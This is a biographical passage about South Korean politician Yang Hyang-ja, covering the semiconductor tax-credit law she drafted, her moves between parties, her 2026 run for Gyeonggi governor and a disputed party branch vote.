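On 4 August 2022, Yang introduced two bills that the press together called the K-Chips Act. One dealt mainly with permits, industrial zones and training. The other, which caused most of the argument, raised the tax credit for investment in plant and equipment. A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes, not its taxable profit. If a large manufacturer spends 10 trillion won on a factory, an 8% credit is worth 800 billion won and a 15% credit is worth 1.5 trillion, provided the company owes enough tax to use the credit.

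| Stage | Large companies | Mid-sized companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force in 2022 | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Yang's bill, August 2022 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Law passed on 23 December 2022 | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Law passed on 30 March 2023 | 15% | 15% | 25% |

The finance ministry had proposed 8% for large companies in July and refused to go much higher because of the cost. The Democrats were willing to accept 10%, but the People Power Party gave up the rate its own committee had drafted and settled for the ministry's. Yang objected publicly. Being an independent had helped her become chair, but it left her without a party to bargain for her once the two parties were negotiating.

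A week after the December vote, President Yoon told the ministry to consider a larger credit, and on 3 January 2023 it proposed 15%, nearly double the rate it had been defending less than two weeks before. The Democrats agreed, and the Assembly passed the increase in March. For 2023 only, companies could claim an extra 10% on investment above their average for the previous three years. The law covered chips and other technologies that the government considered strategic, such as batteries and vaccines.

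Yang drafted the package and made 20% the figure against which people judged the December law. But the rate that passed in March came from the finance ministry after the president intervened, and it needed Democratic votes. American subsidies and a deep slump in memory prices would have put pressure on the government in any case. Bloomberg's description of her as "the lead architect of a nationwide effort" to support the industry, carried in the Australian Financial Review, is therefore too generous. In February 2025, after she had lost her seat, the Assembly raised the credit for chip investment to the rates she had proposed, 20% for large companies and 30% for small ones.

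Critics on the left objected to the cost and to who would benefit. The finance ministry expected its January plan to reduce tax revenue by more than 3.6 trillion won in 2024 alone. Small companies got the higher rate, but most of the money would go to Samsung and SK hynix, the country's other big memory maker, because they do most of the investing. The critics added that both companies had to keep building factories to stay in business, so the state might be paying them to do what they would have done anyway.

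Supporters of the credit replied that the companies could build abroad, where other governments were now offering subsidies. It is hard to tell from Samsung's actions whether the credit affected where it built. In March 2023, two weeks before the vote, Samsung announced plans to invest 300 trillion won over twenty years in a new complex at Yongin, south of Seoul. By then the larger credit was widely expected to pass, but Samsung might have chosen Yongin without it. The critics were surely right about who would gain most. Yang had sold her Samsung shares in 2020 and had nothing obvious to gain, though she was once again asking for something her former employer badly wanted.

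### The chip rivalry between the United States and China

Yang saw the credit as part of a contest between states. In a January 2023 interview with Bloomberg, she said that the United States, China and Japan were spending billions of dollars on their own supply chains, which made South Korea's future role in the industry uncertain. The country had done very well while most others were content to buy its memory chips.

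American policy was a more immediate problem. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips, including memory. Samsung and SK hynix received a one-year exemption for their Chinese factories, including the Xi'an plant, which made a large part of Samsung's flash memory and which Yang had cited as an example of fast construction. Companies that took American subsidies also had to accept limits on expanding in China.

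By August 2023, two months after launching her own party, Yang was urging the United States to abandon this approach. She told the Financial Times that sanctions would make China work harder to develop its own technology, and that South Korea would then face a much stronger competitor. She also warned that the United States could turn its allies against it if it kept putting its own industry first.

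Her first argument is plausible but incomplete. China had been putting large sums into its chip industry since at least 2014, so it would have tried to catch up even without sanctions. The controls gave it a stronger motive but made the best equipment harder to get. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly Chinese firms can replace that equipment. Yang's position also suited Samsung and SK hynix, which had factories in China to protect. But South Korea sold a large share of its chips to China and relied on the United States for its defence, so a Korean politician with no ties to Samsung could also have wanted less conflict between the two countries.

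## Three further parties and the run for Gyeonggi governor, 2023–2026

### Hope of Korea

When Yang agreed to lead the conservatives' chip committee in 2022, she said she would not join a party, but a year later she founded one. On 26 June 2023 she gathered supporters in Seoul to announce Hope of Korea, which is roughly when some accounts date the party's founding. But South Korean law requires a new party to set up regional branches with more than 1,000 members each before it can found a central party. Yang's group held its founding convention on 28 August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yang Hyang-ja's New Party 'Hanguk-ui Huimang' Officially Launched*, so that is the better founding date.

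Her stated reason was that the two main parties cared only about power. She told the June meeting that South Korea had finished catching up with the leading countries and would decline unless it became one itself. She said people had once called overtaking Japan and the United States in chips a futile dream, but Korean companies had done it in little more than ten years.

The party's programme was to revive industry through science and technology, and to train people for it. Its oddest proposal was Yang's plan to run the party itself on a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers so that nobody can secretly alter old entries. The Asia Business Daily's *Declaration of the Founding of the 'Blockchain Party'* describes a platform where members would prove their identity digitally, put forward proposals and watch the party's money move in real time. She said this would end corruption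 such as politicians handing each other envelopes of cash. It is hard to see how, because a blockchain protects only the information entered in it, and people would not record their bribes there.

The 1,023 founding supporters included professors and a former head of new business at the Samsung group, but no other sitting lawmaker joined. Yang said she was not interested in how many lawmakers joined. Asia Economy reported the next day that she aimed to win 50 of the Assembly's 300 seats in the 2024 election.

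### The Reform Party and Yongin A

Hope of Korea lasted less than five months and never ran in a general election. On 24 January 2024 Yang merged it into the Reform Party, which Lee Jun-seok had founded a few days earlier. Lee was a former leader of the People Power Party who had fallen out with President Yoon. He and Yang said they agreed with each other's vision and values, but the two tiny parties also had a practical reason to combine, with the election only eleven weeks away.

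Lee became party leader and Yang floor leader, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Reform New Party to Rename as 'Hanguk-ui Huimang' After General Election*. At first, Yang had no other lawmakers to lead. The two agreed to keep the Reform Party's name until the election and then change it to Hope of Korea, but the change never happened. Lee gained a seat in the Assembly, which his party had lacked, and someone who could speak with authority about chips, while Yang gained a much better-known partner.

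On 5 February she announced she would run in Yongin A rather than Gwangju. The constituency contains the site of Samsung's planned chip complex, and she promised to make Yongin the "world semiconductor capital". It also had no sitting lawmaker. The last one had lost the seat in August 2023 over a bribery charge, and an earlier one had gone to prison for breaking the law on political funds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Voter Sentiment Swings' Yongin Gap... The Decisive Point in the 'Semiconductor Capital'*. A newcomer with a career outside politics might have done well there.

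The party concentrated on this "semiconductor belt", with Lee running in neighbouring Hwaseong. In March its leaders visited Samsung's Hwaseong plant, where Yang promised a "K-Chips Act Season 2", six amendments that would, among other things, extend the tax credits for chip investment from the end of 2024 to the end of 2030. The Asia Business Daily's *Trust in the Semiconductor Belt* took the visit as a sign that the party was putting most of its effort into the area.

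About three weeks before the vote, the press reported that she might leave the party because she wanted more people from advanced science and technology on its list of candidates for the proportional seats. Cheon Ha-ram, another senior figure in the party, replied that the list already included a bioengineer Yang had recommended and that nobody understood her complaint, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Talent Requested by Yang Hyang-ja Is Already Included*. She stayed in the party, and on 25 March she said she would accept a contest with the People Power Party's candidate, Lee Won-mo, to decide which of them should stand. Her condition, according to Asia Economy, was that voters should judge the two on their careers alone, without party names.

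She came third on 10 April with 4,543 votes (3.21%), and the Democratic candidate won. Lee Jun-seok won his seat in Hwaseong, so a Reform Party candidate could win in the chip belt, although he was far more famous than Yang. Her result suggests that few voters in Yongin A chose a candidate for their knowledge of chips. Talking about a joint candidate two weeks before the election probably did not help her, since it gave voters reason to think she might drop out.

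### Joining the People Power Party

Yang stayed in the Reform Party for about a year after her defeat. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office for declaring martial law the previous December, and the country had to elect a successor within sixty days. The Reform Party had already chosen Lee Jun-seok as its candidate. Yang also wanted to run, and on 10 April she applied to join the People Power Party.

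Beyond her own candidacy, she said she wanted to help remake the party as a new kind of conservative force focused mainly on economic growth and advanced industry, according to Asia Economy. Kwon Young-se, leading the party through the crisis, welcomed her and praised her record in the chip industry. The party also had good reason to want candidates who had played no part in Yoon's government.

Three days later she announced her candidacy at an AI start-up in Seoul. She promised to make South Korea's AI industry the best in the world within three years, create five companies worth 100 trillion won each, and build advanced industrial clusters across the country. She also promised to train a million people in science, technology and mathematics and to raise national income to $100,000 a head, nearly three times the level at the time. These were targets more than policies, and meeting the first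 would have meant overtaking the United States and China in AI by 2028, an extraordinary achievement for any government.

She argued that she should be nominated because she could win votes other conservatives could not. In The Asia Business Daily's *Yang Hyang-ja Declares Candidacy for People Power Party Presidential Primary* she listed Honam, companies, salaried workers, women, young people and scientists. The party shortlisted eight candidates, including Yang, but eliminated her when it reduced the field to four on 22 April. It chose the four using opinion polls that excluded supporters of other parties, which did not help a candidate who hoped to attract people from Honam. But the polls did include many women and salaried workers, too few of whom chose her.

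She did better that summer. After the party lost the presidential election, she announced a run for its leadership, but on 31 July she switched to the Supreme Council race. She expected the reformers, with whom the press grouped her, to lose the leadership to the faction still loyal to Yoon, and she wanted to restrain whoever won. The Asia Business Daily's *Yang Hyang-ja Shifts to Supreme Council Bid* (2025) reported that she also argued a reformist leader would be only a "figurehead" if hardliners controlled the council. This was a fair reading of the rules, since Han Dong-hoon had lost the leadership in December 2024 because the council's elected members resigned together.

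Yang won a council seat at the convention on 22 August. Jang Dong-hyeok, who had opposed Yoon's removal, became leader a few days later. Yang could now pursue the purpose she had described, but she lacked the allies to restrain Jang.

### The charge of opportunism

Yang's own statements could support a charge of opportunism. In April 2020 she asked people in Gwangju to "firmly support President Moon Jae-in", as Lim reported in *[Interview] Yang Hyang-ja*. That July she offered herself to the Democrats as the "political engineer" who would make Moon's New Deal succeed, according to Asia Economy. In 2023 she dismissed the politics of both main parties as a struggle for vested interests. Less than two years later she sought the presidential nomination of one of them, three days after applying to join it.

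The timing of her moves looks worse than the quotations. She left the Democrats when they were about to expel her, gave up her own party before it had contested an election, and left the Reform Party after it had chosen someone else as its presidential candidate. Her constant emphasis on science and technology is a weak defence. Every large party in South Korea says it supports the chip industry, so a politician can sincerely support it and still join whichever party has a nomination to offer.

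Judging by what Yang said at each move, her answer is that the parties changed or failed while her aims stayed the same. In 2022 she said the Democratic Party was no longer the one she had joined. At the launch of Hope of Korea she complained that South Koreans support or oppose policies according to their faction. On this view, a party is a means of getting things done, and she was right to leave when it stopped being useful.

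This has some merit. She made much the same case for tax credits as an independent and as a Reform Party candidate. She also passed up better opportunities than the ones she took. The conservatives courted her in 2022, when they held the presidency, but she joined them only after they had lost it. In April 2022, while her application to rejoin the Democrats was pending, they badly needed her vote and she refused to give it. The critics are right that elections determined when she joined the Reform Party and the People Power Party, but someone who cared mainly about office would have acted very differently in 2022.

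### The race for Gyeonggi

In early 2026 the People Power Party was struggling to find strong candidates for the June local elections. The Korea Times reported that two of its best-known lawmakers had declined to run for mayor of Seoul, and that by 9 March only two people, neither a sitting lawmaker, had entered that primary. Gyeonggi, a province of about 14 million people, was even less attractive to candidates. Yang later said the party held seven of the province's sixty parliamentary seats.

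She won the nomination in a primary held on 30 April and 1 May. The party had already chosen its candidates for the other fifteen big mayoral and provincial races, according to The Korea Times' *Main opposition picks supreme council member as candidate for Gyeonggi Province governor* (2026). Her opponent was Choo Mi-ae, a six-term Democratic lawmaker who had been Moon's justice minister and was famous for her battles with Yoon when he was prosecutor general. Yang presented the election as a contest between "a fighter and a worker".

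The Reform Party, which Yang had left a year before, was running Cho Eung-chon, and conservatives wondered whether he or Yang would withdraw. In an April interview with The Asia Business Daily, *Gyeonggi Province Will See a Contest Between a Fighter and a Worker*, Yang said it was too early to discuss an alliance but that she might consider one later if voters wanted it. She added that a few politicians should not decide the matter among themselves.

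She promised to defend the province's position in chips. The day before the election, she held a press conference to oppose a draft government decree under the Semiconductor Special Act. The decree would have allowed new chip clusters only outside the Seoul area, as Jeong reported in *Yang Hyang-ja slams plan to exclude Gyeonggi Province from semiconductor cluster designation* (2026). She had a reasonable industrial argument, since Samsung and SK hynix already have most of their Korean factories and engineers in Gyeonggi, and chipmakers benefit from being close to their suppliers.

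But the decree would have helped regions like Honam, where she had once wanted Samsung to invest, and a year earlier she had promised clusters across the country. Her critics could fairly say that her view of where factories belong had changed with her constituency. In her defence, she had argued in 2022, while still representing Gwangju, that universities around Seoul should be free to train more chip engineers.

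Choo won on 3 June and became the first woman to govern a South Korean province. Yang received 2,689,879 votes, or 39.37%. In 2022 the People Power Party's candidate had won almost 49% in Gyeonggi and lost by fewer than 9,000 votes, but the party had just won the presidency. The presidential election of June 2025 is a fairer comparison, and the party's candidate took about 38% in Gyeonggi that time. Yang therefore did about as well as her party could expect, and her semiconductor background seems to have added little.

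### On the council after the defeat

Yang kept her seat on the Supreme Council. At the end of July she told Channel A that she would resign if it would change anything, and that she was preparing for the party to win in Gyeonggi next time. A court had just given Yoon a suspended prison sentence that, if it stood, would oblige the party to repay 39.7 billion won in election costs. Although she had been trying to rejoin the Democrats when Yoon ran for president, Yang called his presidency a failure of "all of us" who had put loyalty to one man above the party's values.

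On 30 July she abstained when the council appointed two members of the party's ethics committee. She said nobody had told her enough about them and that her conscience did not allow her to vote. Jeong reported her argument that people would not accept the committee's decisions if they suspected it of serving one faction.

### The Yongin A branch vote

In October Yang tried to become head of the party's branch in Yongin A, where she had come third in 2024. A branch head organises the local party and usually has an advantage in becoming its next parliamentary candidate, so the post mattered for the 2028 election. Jang had introduced direct votes by party members for these positions. An automated system was supposed to call each member up to four times.

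Yoon Jae-bok beat Yang in the run-off on 8 October, but the system had not made all the calls. One council member said 44 people had received none. The party blamed a phone company's spam filter. On 12 October Jang announced a new run-off, saying the party had to correct the violation of members' voting rights whether or not it had affected the result.

Yang objected that there had been errors in the first round too, and that the party should investigate before anyone voted again. Three days later she demanded an inquiry into all the branch contests and a complete rerun. She told the council that her phone had not rung by 3 p.m. on voting day and that the first call came at 4.15, although party staff said the system had already called her three times by 3 p.m. She also passed on reports that ineligible people had taken part, but 김 noted in *양향자 "용인갑 외에도 'ARS 오류' 제보"⋯경선 '전면 재선거' 요구* (2026)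 that these were unconfirmed. She refused to stand in the new run-off, saying she wanted to avoid a conflict of interest.

The secretary-general, Jung Hee-yong, answered that his committee had noticed the fault on the day and offered both candidates a fresh vote. He said the candidates had chosen to count the votes instead and signed a promise not to contest the result. He accused Yang of undermining the party's system. When she tried to reply, the council member beside her switched off her microphone.

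Her demand was particularly awkward for Jang because he had joined protesters in Seoul's Olympic Park who were calling for a full rerun of the June elections after polling stations ran short of ballot papers. Yang told the council that she was applying the same principle to the party, according to Pressian.

On 16 October the party cancelled the new run-off and let Yoon Jae-bok's win stand, because Yang would not take part. According to 김, Jung said the phone company had found no spam blocking in nine other contests. In a radio interview on 20 October, Yang said she accepted her defeat and was asking for an investigation only as a council member. She said the call records would show whom the system had called and how often, but that the party would not release them, citing privacy (채, 2026, *지금 국회의원 선거 치르면 국민의힘이 압승... 경기도서만 45석 싹쓸이*). Three days later she was still asking Jang to have them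 compared with the membership list.

The signed promise weakened her case for another vote, but it did not excuse the party from explaining the fault. She would probably have achieved more by asking only for the records. Her demand that every contest start again, based largely on unconfirmed reports, made it easy for Jung to treat her as a bad loser, and her refusal of the run-off gave the party a simple way to end the matter.

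She was already thinking about 2028. In the same radio interview, she predicted that the party would win about 45 of Gyeonggi's sixty seats if the election were held then. In a Gallup Korea poll that month, 47% of people wanted opposition candidates to do well, while 34% preferred the government's. But only 27% supported the People Power Party itself, against 36% for the Democrats.

In late October she also attacked Choo for declaring a financial emergency in Gyeonggi and cutting spending. Yang argued that the province's debt, at about 13% of its budget, was below the average for the country's provinces and big cities. Choo's Democratic predecessor, Kim Dong-yeon, had made the same argument. Choo replied that how fast the debt was growing also mattered, as 김 reported.

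The ethics committee soon caused the kind of trouble Yang had warned about in July. Present and former members alleged that the party had fabricated disciplinary cases. On 26 November, Newspim reported that Jang's supporters and allies of Han Dong-hoon had clashed openly in the Supreme Council and that the dispute now threatened the leadership.
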